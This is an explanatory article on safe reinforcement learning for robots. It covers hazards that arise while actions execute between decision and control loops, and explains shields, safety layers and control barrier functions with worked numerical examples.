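# Safety during the execution of actions in reinforcement learning, and how it differs from safety in high-level decisions

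## Decisions, control loops and where harm can arise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to avoid outcomes its designers regard as harmful, such as a collision or too much force on a surface. Much of the research focuses on how the system can choose safe actions. But a physical machine takes time to carry out an action, so harm can also arise after the choice, while the motors are executing it.

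*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) sets a robot arm the task of pushing a peg through a maze by touch alone. The peg is 30 mm across, and the channel is 50 mm wide with three loose spheres in it. Each decision sends the peg to a new target up to 3 cm away, and the arm breaks its safety rule if it ever presses on anything with more than 30 newtons of force, about the weight of a 3 kg bag. Suppose the arm picks a target straight ahead and the estimated risk of the move is low. On the way, the peg drifts a few millimetres to one side, catches a sphere and wedges it against the wall. The force exceeds the limit before the next decision is due, even though the choice of target was sound given what the arm could measure at the time.

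### Reward, cost and the constrained Markov decision process

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lays out the standard vocabulary. At each time step $t$, the learner, or agent, observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward over the long run. In the peg example, the state consists of the peg's position, its speed and the forces at its tip, the action is the next target, and the reward could be progress towards the exit.

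The word "safe" has at least four meanings in this literature, by the same authors' count: consistent performance, respect for constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. Harm during a movement falls mostly under respect for constraints, and the usual model for that is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost $c$ to the reward $r$ and puts a ceiling $d$ on the cost:

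$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The cost is often 1 at a constraint violation (an event the designer has marked as unsafe) and 0 otherwise. Because the ceiling applies to an average, the model permits some violations. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a ceiling of 0.1 allows roughly one run in ten to end in a collision, ignoring the discount. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez separate such cumulative constraints from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step. A cumulative limit suits an electric car's battery, since only the total drain matters. A limit on contact force is instantaneous, because a robot arm's gentle pushing a moment ago does not offset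 pushing too hard now.

The formula has a single time index, $t$, and a designer has to decide what one step represents. If a step is one decision, the cost has to summarize everything that happens between two decisions, for instance as the highest force during that time. The policy can learn from that number afterwards, but it cannot respond to the force until the next step.

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write two clocks into the constraint. Their high-level policy sets a subgoal, an intermediate target, every $k$ steps, and a low-level policy acts at every step to reach it. The cost becomes a double sum:

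$$J_c=\mathbb{E}\sum_{\tau}\ \sum_{t=k\tau}^{k\tau+k-1} c(s_t,a_t)\ \le\ d .$$

The outer sum runs over subgoals, and the inner sum runs over the steps spent pursuing each one. Both policies share one budget $d$. A collision therefore adds the same amount whether a bad subgoal or poor execution caused it, and the total alone doesn't show which policy needs to be fixed.

### The decision loop and the control loop

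Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani call the two cycles the decision loop and the control loop. In the slow decision loop the policy picks a high-level action, such as a target for the peg. In the fast control loop a controller turns that target into a stream of small commands. Their controller moves the arm in a straight line from its current position towards the target until the arm is within 2 mm of it or a time limit expires. The time limit is needed because some targets lie behind a wall, where the arm can never reach them.

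This split is common on robot arms. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that in tasks with sustained contact, learned policies mostly output targets for position, force or stiffness and leave the motor torques to a controller. The rates differ between laboratories. The system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) computes new targets at 10 Hz for a controller that runs at 1,000 Hz. *USER* (2026) describes one arm with the same rates and another, without force sensors, whose position controller runs at 200 Hz. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), the policy runs at 50 Hz and the controller at 1,000 Hz. This controller calculates each torque as a term proportional to the difference between the commanded and actual joint positions, minus a damping term that grows with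 speed, and clips the result to the motors' limits.

So a controller on these machines takes between 20 and 100 steps for each decision. The target stays where the policy last put it throughout those steps, and the controller keeps driving the arm towards it even if the reason for choosing it no longer holds.

Running the policy itself 1,000 times a second would close the gap, but it would make learning harder. A one-minute task takes 600 decisions at 10 Hz and 60,000 at 1,000 Hz, and with more decisions it is harder to determine which ones earned the reward. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani write that larger actions mean fewer decisions and more efficient learning, but also a higher risk of a violation.

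### What makes an action high-level

A high-level action takes many control steps to carry out. A low-level action is the command for one control step, such as a small displacement, a velocity or a motor torque. The distinction depends only on an action's duration relative to the control step, so the same movement can be high-level in one system and low-level in another.

The options framework, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999, makes this precise. An option is a course of action that extends over time, defined by a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) points out that ordinary actions, called primitive actions, are also options, but ones that stop after one step.

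Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, carry the idea over to safety. They define the probability that an option $o$, started in state $s$ and lasting $T$ steps, runs to its end safely as

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The product multiplies the safety probabilities of the individual steps, assuming they are independent once the path is known, and the expectation averages over all the paths the option might take. With $T=1$ the formula reduces to $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$, the usual check on a single action, while $T=50$ covers a whole manoeuvre. If every step is 99% safe, the fifty-step manoeuvre is safe with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. A designer using a 95% threshold would therefore approve each step when checking it alone but reject the manoeuvre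 as a whole.

Their test environment, LogiCity, also shows that whether an action counts as low-level or high-level depends on the system. LogiCity is a simulated town on a grid, where a primitive action moves the agent by one cell and an option takes it to the next intersection. The one-cell move is the lowest-level action in the simulation, but a real car would need many steering and braking commands to make the same move. Compared with the commands its brake controller handles, "go one cell north" would be a high-level action.

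### Hazards that arise during the motion

An execution hazard is a danger that arises while an action is being carried out, even if the action looked safe when the policy chose it. Zhang, Dai and colleagues use "execution" differently. They divide their field into safe exploration and safe execution, where "execution" means the deployment of a finished policy, as opposed to its training. Execution hazards in the narrower sense used here occur during both training and deployment.

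Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani name several sources, including sensor noise. When the peg is in the middle of the maze channel, it has 10 mm of free space on either side. A 5 mm error in the position reading uses up half of that, and a path that is straight and central by the robot's measurements may scrape the wall. Sensors also degrade, and Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) observe in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that a robot usually has no measurement of how worn or badly calibrated its sensors are.

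Delay in the motors or brakes has a similar effect. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a robot vehicle, studied by Hester and Stone, whose braking system responded with a significant lag. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s whose brakes respond 0.2 seconds late travels 20 cm before it begins to slow down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also note that safety checks add delay, because the system must inspect each action before passing it on. In their experiments, they delayed actions by up to 20 steps in four simulated tasks, and two strong learning algorithms earned less reward as the delay grew. Delaying rewards did much less damage, with a significant drop only at around 100 steps. These experiments measured reward, not safety violations, but the mechanism is the same for both, because a late action is carried out in a different state from the one the policy chose it for.

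Harm can also arise from dynamics that the model of the robot leaves out, such as a worn joint, a heavier load than usual, or momentum. Gorbov and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that accelerates too hard on the way to a subgoal that is itself safe. Ascari and colleagues built a crude form of momentum into one of their maps by giving the agent a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, whatever it has just chosen. An agent that tries to turn away from pedestrians at the last moment may therefore walk into them.

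Obstacles can also move. A person reaching across a workbench can put a hand in the arm's path in the tenth of a second between two decisions, and no estimate made before the hand appeared could have included it. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani created disturbances of this sort in their real maze tests by having someone push the arm with a stick at random moments.

Contact is the hardest source of harm to deal with. While the peg moves through air, small errors have small effects. Zhang, Dai and colleagues explain that the governing equations switch abruptly when a robot goes from free motion to impact, and again between sticking and sliding, so a safety guarantee derived for one regime often fails at the transition to the next. During contact, position errors also produce force. The maze robot's controller behaves like a spring between the peg and its target, with a stiffness that the policy sets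 between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall stops the peg 3 cm short of its target, the softest setting presses with 9 newtons. The stiffest presses with 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 newtons, which is the entire permitted force, before any allowance for the impact itself.

### Hazards that lie in the choice

Other dangers arise from the decision itself, however well the controller executes it. The simplest is an unsafe subgoal, where the policy sends the robot somewhere it should not be and the controller takes it there accurately.

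A subgoal can also be safe in itself but unsafe to reach. Gorbov and colleagues trained a high-level policy to prefer subgoals in safe regions, and it learned to place them behind obstacles. The subgoals themselves were safe, but the low-level policy had to find its own long way around the obstacles, which it did badly. The researchers had to add a second estimate, of the cost the robot would incur after accepting a subgoal.

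Exploration differs from other hazards because an agent has to try new things to improve. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez therefore describe exploration and safety as conflicting. Safe exploration is the attempt to learn by trial while keeping violations rare during training. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that a learner without a model of its surroundings usually has to commit some violations before it can avoid them. Caution also has a drawback. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that agents cannot explore aggressively on real machines, so their data cover very little of what could happen. A risk estimate trained on such data will be weakest in the regions the agent has never visited. Exploration happens at the low level too, for instance when a robot tries a new stiffness, but a high-level action can take the robot much further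 from familiar states before anyone checks it again.

The last hazard in this group is the irrecoverable state, which Thomas and colleagues define as one that is not yet a violation but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car that has not hit the pedestrian in front of it but can no longer avoid doing so. In an invented example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 2 seconds and 15 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 12 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the collision is unavoidable. The stopping time also determines how far ahead the driver has to look, here 2 seconds, or 20 decisions at 10 Hz. Thomas and colleagues assume that such a horizon exists and is short, because a learned model's predictions get worse the further ahead they run. Ascari and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which a car accelerates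 towards a green light. This is not unsafe at the time, but it may leave the car too little road to stop in when the light turns red.

The two groups differ in when the evidence of danger becomes available. The agent can take the wall in front of the subgoal and the car's stopping distance into account when it chooses, but the rolling sphere and the slipping joint show up only once the motion has begun. The border is not sharp, and arguably does not exist, because a policy with a good enough model would account for how often spheres roll and joints slip when choosing. The definition by Ascari and colleagues includes this risk by averaging over everything that may happen while the option runs, which leads to better choices. But an option that is 95% safe still goes wrong one time in twenty, and then only something that runs during the motion can react to the particular failure. Some bad choices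 also cannot be corrected during the motion. For example, no controller can react fast enough to prevent a collision when the car is 12 metres from the pedestrian.

### How far a robot moves between checks

The distance a robot travels between safety checks is its speed divided by the check rate. At 1 m/s, it moves 10 cm between checks at 10 checks per second, 2 cm at 50, 5 mm at 200 and 1 mm at 1,000. If its only safety check is in a 10 Hz decision loop, a robot moving at this speed travels each 10 cm relying on a check made at its earlier position.

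Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, give the general form of this bound. If a system's state can change at a rate of at most $\Delta$, then at a time $\tau$ after a measurement it lies within $\tau\Delta$ of the measured value. They also point out that meeting a safety condition at each measurement does not guarantee meeting it between measurements. One remedy is to keep the system a margin away from the true boundary. The margins they derive from this bound grow in proportion to the interval between measurements. In a 50 mm channel, a 10 cm margin leaves no room to move, while a 1 mm margin leaves nearly the whole channel usable. The other remedy is to shorten the interval. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also relies on high-frequency sampling to keep the error between updates small.

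Faster checks reduce how far a robot travels before it detects a danger, but they do not shorten its braking distance. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop. In the worst case, it travels 20 cm after the danger appears if it checks at 10 Hz, and 10.1 cm if it checks at 1,000 Hz. Reducing the distance much further requires better brakes or a lower speed. Fast checks also need fresh data. Joint positions and contact forces can arrive at the rate of the control loop, but a camera that delivers 30 images a second gives a 1,000 Hz check the same image about 33 times in a row.

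Designers can reduce harm at three points. They can help the system choose better, with a safety filter that screens each proposed action or with subgoals that are safe to approach as well as to occupy. They can have the system intervene during the motion, for example with a safety critic (a learned estimate of the risk ahead) that runs inside the control loop and hands over to a recovery policy when the risk gets too high. They can also make the motion less harmful, so that an undetected mistake does less damage. For the peg in the maze, these measures would be, in order, a target with more clearance around it, a halt as soon as the measured force starts to climb, and a spring at its softest setting, so that the peg presses on a wall 3 cm short of the target with 9 newtons instead of 30.

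## Checking each action before it runs: shields, safety layers and barrier functions (from 2017)

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes before the machine carries it out, and allows, alters or replaces it. To do this, the filter must predict the action's effects. The best-known filters of the late 2010s differ mainly in what they use to make that prediction. Some use a coarse model written by an engineer, some use a small neural network fitted to logged data, and others use equations of motion with a learned correction.

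### Shields built from a specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the shield into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the study of how to prove mathematically that a system obeys a written specification. Its running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second at all times, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the inflow valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must also keep each setting for at least three seconds.

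The designer writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as $G$ ("at every step from now on") and $X$ ("at the next step"). The limits on the water become $G(\text{level}>0)\wedge G(\text{level}<100)$. The rule for opening the valve becomes

$$G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big),$$

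so a valve that opens at the next step has to stay open for the two steps after that. A mirror-image rule covers closing. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a model with finitely many states that describes how the water level can change. It need not be exact, but it has to include everything the real tank might do.

An algorithm turns the specification and the abstraction into a game. On each turn the environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the play ever reaches a forbidden state. Starting from all the permitted states, the algorithm strikes out those from which the environment can force a loss, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, from which the controller can stay safe for ever. In game state $x$, after observation $l$, the shield allows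 the actions that lead back into $W$:

$$\text{allowed}(x,l)=\{a : \text{next}(x,l,a)\in W\}.$$

The tank's game has 602 states, and computing a shield for it took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and inflow at 2 litres a second can add 6 litres in that time, which takes the tank from 93 to 99 but from 94 to the forbidden 100. Opening the valve is therefore a short high-level action, and the shield correctly rejects it at 94 litres even though the next second would be harmless. It can do this only because the designer wrote the three-second hold into the specification.

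A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice only if it is not allowed, which also works with a trained policy that can't be retrained. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield runs the first safe one. For learning with a post-posed shield, Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. With either choice, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

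The experiments tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, giving it a turning radius of about 23 pixels. Its shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In most tests the shielded agents also learned faster, though in Seaquest the shield made no difference to the score.

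The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The game counts any other behaviour as a win for the controller, and the shield then no longer protects anything. For example, a tank holding 93 litres could overflow if its inflow reached 3 litres a second. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an abstraction the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one there is no way to tell which actions are safe in which state.

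Absolute safety is also too much to ask where almost any action carries some small risk. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a kind of shield that works with probabilities instead. Given a model with transition probabilities $P$, the risk of action $a$ over the next $h$ steps is

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1),$$

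where $\text{risk}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from $s'$ in the remaining steps. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\epsilon$. In some states every action exceeds the threshold although nothing has gone wrong yet, and there the shield allows only the least risky one. Their example is an agent at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7. If it keeps its speed it will be at position 5 after one step, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two more steps. The shield therefore permits only braking at position 3. The designer has to supply the model here too.

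### The safety layer

A robot's velocity or thrust can take infinitely many values, so a filter cannot list the allowed ones. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a last layer to the policy that moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. They start from a safety signal $c$, a measured quantity such as the temperature in a data centre, which must stay at or below a limit $C$. A small neural network predicts how the next action will change it:

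$$c_{\text{next}}\approx c+g\cdot a .$$

The network reads the current state and outputs $g$, which gives the effect of each component of the action on the signal. Because the prediction is linear in $a$, the correction needs no iterative solver. The layer looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal $u$ that respects the limit:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\|a-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g\cdot a\le C .$$

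If $u$ already respects the limit, the answer is $a=u$. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary $c+g\cdot a=C$, and the shortest way there runs along $g$, so $a=u-\lambda g$ for some positive number $\lambda$. Putting this into the boundary equation gives $c+g\cdot u-\lambda\,(g\cdot g)=C$, and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$a=u-\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{g\cdot u+c-C}{g\cdot g}\Big)\,g .$$

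Suppose the policy proposes $u=1$ when $g=0.5$, $c=0.8$ and $C=1$. The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit. Dividing 0.3 by $g\cdot g=0.25$ gives $\lambda=1.2$, so the corrected action is 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The predicted signal is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, which equals the limit.

The formula assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time. With several constraints, the layer computes $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction. In a corner, this might push a robot away from one wall and into the other. Dalal and colleagues had no problems with corners in their tests, and they suggest treating the smaller of the two wall distances as a single signal. SEditor, the method in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022), trains two policies instead of using the linear formula. One proposes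 actions that earn reward, and the other learns to edit them to reduce violations while giving up as little reward as possible. The editor can represent constraints of any shape, but it has to learn them by trial and error, so it offers no guarantee during training.

Dalal and colleagues trained each network on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and one hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough. The data mattered more than the network's accuracy. When they kept one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, the predictions got better but the safety layer got worse. They then trained policies on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that chases a target inside a box and two with a spaceship that has to reach a target without touching the walls. With the safety layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the ten runs of each task. A comparison agent that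 was penalized for coming near a wall kept violating the limit at all six widths of the penalty zone they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

The count of zero violations depends partly on a margin that the researchers set by hand. The policy chose the ball's velocity only at every fourth time step, and the simulator held it constant in between. The box ran from 0 to 1 in each direction, but the layer started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. The spaceship tasks used a gap of 0.05 in front of each wall, in a corridor of width 1. A craft with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so a gap of 0.05 is enough only while $v^2$ is at most $0.1b$. The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it cannot account for this stopping distance. Dalal and colleagues openly accept this limit because they aim at physical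 systems in which correcting one or a few actions is enough to avert a violation.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier function restricts how fast a system may approach the limit, as well as forbidding it to cross. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, define a function $h(s)$ that is non-negative wherever the system is safe, and require of every action that

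$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le 1 .$$

If $h$ is a car's distance to the nearest forbidden point and $\eta=0.2$, a car 10 m away may move 2 m closer in this step, 1.6 m in the next and 1.28 m in the one after, so it can keep approaching without ever reaching the point. With $\eta=1$ the condition requires only that the next state be safe, and with $\eta=0$ the car may not move any closer.

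To apply the condition, the filter has to predict $s_{t+1}$. Cheng and colleagues write the motion as $s_{t+1}=F(s_t)+G(s_t)\,a_t+d(s_t)$, where $F$ and $G$ come from a rough physical model and $d$ is whatever that model gets wrong. They learn $d$ from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns an estimate $\mu$ together with its uncertainty $\sigma$. For a linear barrier function $h=p\cdot s+q$, the filter then solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic programme, at every step. It searches for the smallest correction $a$ to the policy's proposal $u$:

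$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon}\ \|a\|+K\epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot\big(F+G(u+a)+\mu\big)-k\,|p|\cdot\sigma+q\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)-\epsilon ,$$

with $u+a$ inside the motors' limits. The term with $k$ subtracts a reserve for the uncertainty, and $k=2$ corresponds to about 95% confidence. The slack $\epsilon$ keeps the problem solvable when no permitted command satisfies the condition. Its price $K$ is enormous, for example $10^{12}$, so the filter uses slack only when it must.

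If the slack is always zero, the system stays in the safe set with the chosen probability. If the slack reaches $\epsilon_{\max}$ but never exceeds it, even in the slightly larger region where $h\ge-\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$, the guarantee is only that the system stays in that larger region. In the car example, a slack of 0.1 m with $\eta=0.2$ means the car may end up half a metre beyond the line.

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's physical model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. Without the filter, two standard learning algorithms badly exceeded this 1-radian limit during training, but neither ever exceeded it with the filter. In the other test, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 m from the cars ahead and behind. It had a crude model of its own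 car and an inaccurate one of the other drivers. Nearly every trial without the filter had collisions, even late in training, but no trial with the filter did.

The method assumes a safe set that the system can stay in. For a car with momentum, "distance greater than zero" is not such a set, because it includes states from which the car can no longer avoid a crash. Computing a valid set is hard, and Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work.

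### What can happen between two checks

For a robot that faces a wall at distance $d$ and follows speed commands exactly, the natural barrier function is $h=d$. In continuous time the barrier condition becomes $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, so the distance may shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha$ times its current value. With $\alpha=2$, the speed in metres per second may be at most twice the distance in metres. A controller that applied this rule at every instant would slow the robot smoothly and keep it from ever touching the wall.

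Suppose instead that the filter checks the rule when the robot is 1 m away and approves 2 m/s, and the controller holds that command for 0.6 seconds. The command satisfies the rule at first, but after 0.1 seconds the robot is 80 cm from the wall and still moving at 2 m/s, where the rule permits only 1.6 m/s. It would travel 1.2 m in the full 0.6 seconds, but it hits the wall after 0.5. In general, a robot that starts $d$ metres from the wall and holds the fastest permitted speed for $T$ seconds travels $2dT$ metres, which is no more than $d$ only if $T$ is at most 0.5. This limit is the same at any starting distance because the permitted speed is proportional to the distance.

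The discrete-time condition that Cheng and colleagues use would reject this command if each model step lasts as long as the hold, because the model would place the robot 20 cm behind the wall. But the condition can still miss a collision between checks. Suppose a small robot drives at 1 m/s towards a pillar 10 cm thick and checks every 0.3 seconds. If it is 10 cm in front of the pillar at one check, the model places it 10 cm behind the pillar at the next. The distance to the pillar is the same both times, so the condition is satisfied even though the path goes through the pillar.

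Breeden and colleagues close the gap by adding a reserve to the continuous-time condition:

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h+\ell\,T\,\Delta .$$

Here $T$ is the time between samples, $\Delta$ is again the state's maximum rate of change, and $\ell$ measures how sharply the terms of the condition change with the state. For the wall rule, $\ell$ is 2. If the robot's top speed is 2 m/s and it holds each command for 0.1 seconds, the reserve is 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 m/s, so at 1 m from the wall the filter permits only 1.6 m/s. At that speed, the robot is 84 cm from the wall when the command expires. The original rule permits 1.68 m/s there, so the robot has obeyed it throughout. The drawback is that the robot can never come closer than 20 cm to the wall. If it held each command for 0.6 seconds, it would have to stay at least 1.2 m away.

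That reserve is larger than it needs to be, because it makes the system obey the original rule at every instant, when safety only requires $h$ to stay non-negative. Breeden and colleagues derive another condition that bounds the change in $h$ directly, and its reserve is at most half as large. For the robot at the wall, the reserve disappears because a constant speed changes the distance at a constant rate. The condition then limits the speed to $d/T$, which for $T=0.5$ is twice the distance, the same rule as at the start of the example. In their simulations, the tighter conditions let a wheeled robot among obstacles and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation complete missions that they could not complete with an earlier method.

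In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), the filter predicts the value of $h$ at the end of the hold and requires a surplus there, proportional to $T$, to cover whatever $h$ can lose before the next sample. The method also handles limits that depend on both the command and the state. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* instead allows a small overshoot. It proves that a system stays inside a slightly enlarged safe set as long as the error from holding commands is small enough. This guarantee is more useful when the boundary is a painted lane marking than when it is a wall. Filters that rely on a backup controller, such as full braking, have the same problem, because the machine holds the backup's commands too. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore recomputes the safe set for a backup that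 updates only at fixed intervals.

Late information creates a similar gap, because the filter checks an action against a past state. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields that stay safe under the worst delay the designer expects. They add the delay to the safety game, so the controller has to win without knowing the current state exactly, a construction also described in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). In the water tank example, if the reading is fresh, the valve may stay open for another second at up to 97 litres, because at most 2 litres will come in. If the reading is two seconds old, another 4 litres may already have arrived, so the limit drops to 93. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a state's controllability is the longest delay under which it still counts as safe. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in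 CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on scenarios that included pedestrians and crossing traffic.

These corrections make the command safe to hold, but the machine still cannot react during the hold. They also depend on the bound $\Delta$, which has to account for everything that can move, so the guarantee does not cover a person's hand if the designer leaves it out.

### Whether filtering spoils learning

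A common objection to filters is that they restrict exploration, so the agent may miss the best policy, which often runs close to the safety limit. The agent may also learn the wrong lesson from a correction. Cheng and colleagues describe a policy that steers a car towards an obstacle while the filter steers it around. If the algorithm then updates the policy based on the proposed action, it is improving a plan the car never carried out. A policy that does not account for the filter can also keep proposing the same unsafe action, making the machine jerk back and forth between the policy's command and the filter's.

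Cheng and colleagues deal with this by adding the filter's past corrections to the policy. A second network learns to reproduce those corrections, and the learning algorithm works from the sum of the policy's action and the network's output, which is close to what the car did. In the pendulum test, the filter had stopped intervening by the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield and its environment together form an ordinary decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes still converges with the shield in place. But convergence doesn't show that the resulting policy is as good as the best safe policy.

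*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not lower the best score a safe policy can reach. It treats the filter as part of the environment, and the policy learns without any information about the filter. If the resulting policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in this filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never violates safety in the original environment. The two best scores are equal because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available, and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no policy can gain by being unsafe.

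The proof assumes a perfect filter, one that intervenes if and only if an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Every training run must start inside that set. The rewards must be bounded, and the environment, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. The filter must also stay on after training. The theorem covers the final result but does not cover how long training takes.

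The hardest assumption to meet is that the filter is perfect. The reserve in the wall example keeps the robot 20 cm away, so no amount of training will get it to a target 10 cm from the wall. Cautious filters like this one do reduce performance, but according to the theorem the loss comes from their caution rather than from filtering itself. The theorem also counts time in steps, so it doesn't cover a collision between two steps unless the designer's model includes what happens there.

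Oh and colleagues tested their filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among four pillars, or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They could not compute a perfect filter, because the exact method is impractical beyond six continuous state dimensions and the benchmark has more than 40 observations. Instead, they trained a fallback policy along with a network that estimates whether a state is safe, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action if the simulated car reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, within a fixed time.

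Over five runs of each task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some, because its network makes errors, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter ended up with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, where high speed keeps bringing the car close to the wall, training was also clearly faster with the rollout-based filter, probably because the car spent less time on crashes. This is good evidence that a filter need not hurt learning, though it comes from only two tasks, both with fixed obstacles. On a real machine, the rollout-based filter would be only as reliable as its simulation.

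### Filters with learned parts

In the safety layer and the value-based filter, a network's output determines whether an action counts as safe, so a learning error can let a dangerous action through. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, design the filter so that such an error limits the system's freedom to act instead. This also partly solves the problem that Cheng and colleagues left open, of finding a set in which the system can stay safe.

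Their method starts from a small set of states $B$, close to an equilibrium such as hovering, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to steer the system into $B$ quickly and safely from as many other states as possible. While the robot is running, the filter uses the equations of motion to simulate the backup policy for $T$ seconds. A state $x$ counts as safe if the simulated path avoids every violation and ends in $B$:

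$$h(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le t\le T}h_S(x_t),\ h_B(x_T)\Big\}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the simulated state after $t$ seconds, $h_S$ is non-negative where there is no violation, and $h_B$ is non-negative inside $B$. The filter applies the barrier condition to this $h$ and changes the task policy's proposed command to the nearest one that satisfies it. This requires no proof about the backup policy, because the filter tests that policy from each state. A learned recovery policy that takes over based on an estimate of risk, by contrast, depends on that estimate being right. A poor backup policy reaches $B$ from fewer states, which leaves the robot a smaller region to work in.

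Yun and colleagues therefore prove only that the best policy under their filter is the best among those this backup policy can certify. It matches the best safe policy overall only if the backup policy can certify that one too. They report complete safety and higher reward than every competing method on two tasks, keeping a wheeled robot in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a loop. The quadrotor's state has 10 dimensions, which is a lot for a method with proofs.

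However, the equations of motion must be known and deterministic, so the system learns how to escape rather than how the world behaves. The guarantee applies to the states at the sampling instants and extends to the motion between them only if the controller updates fast enough.

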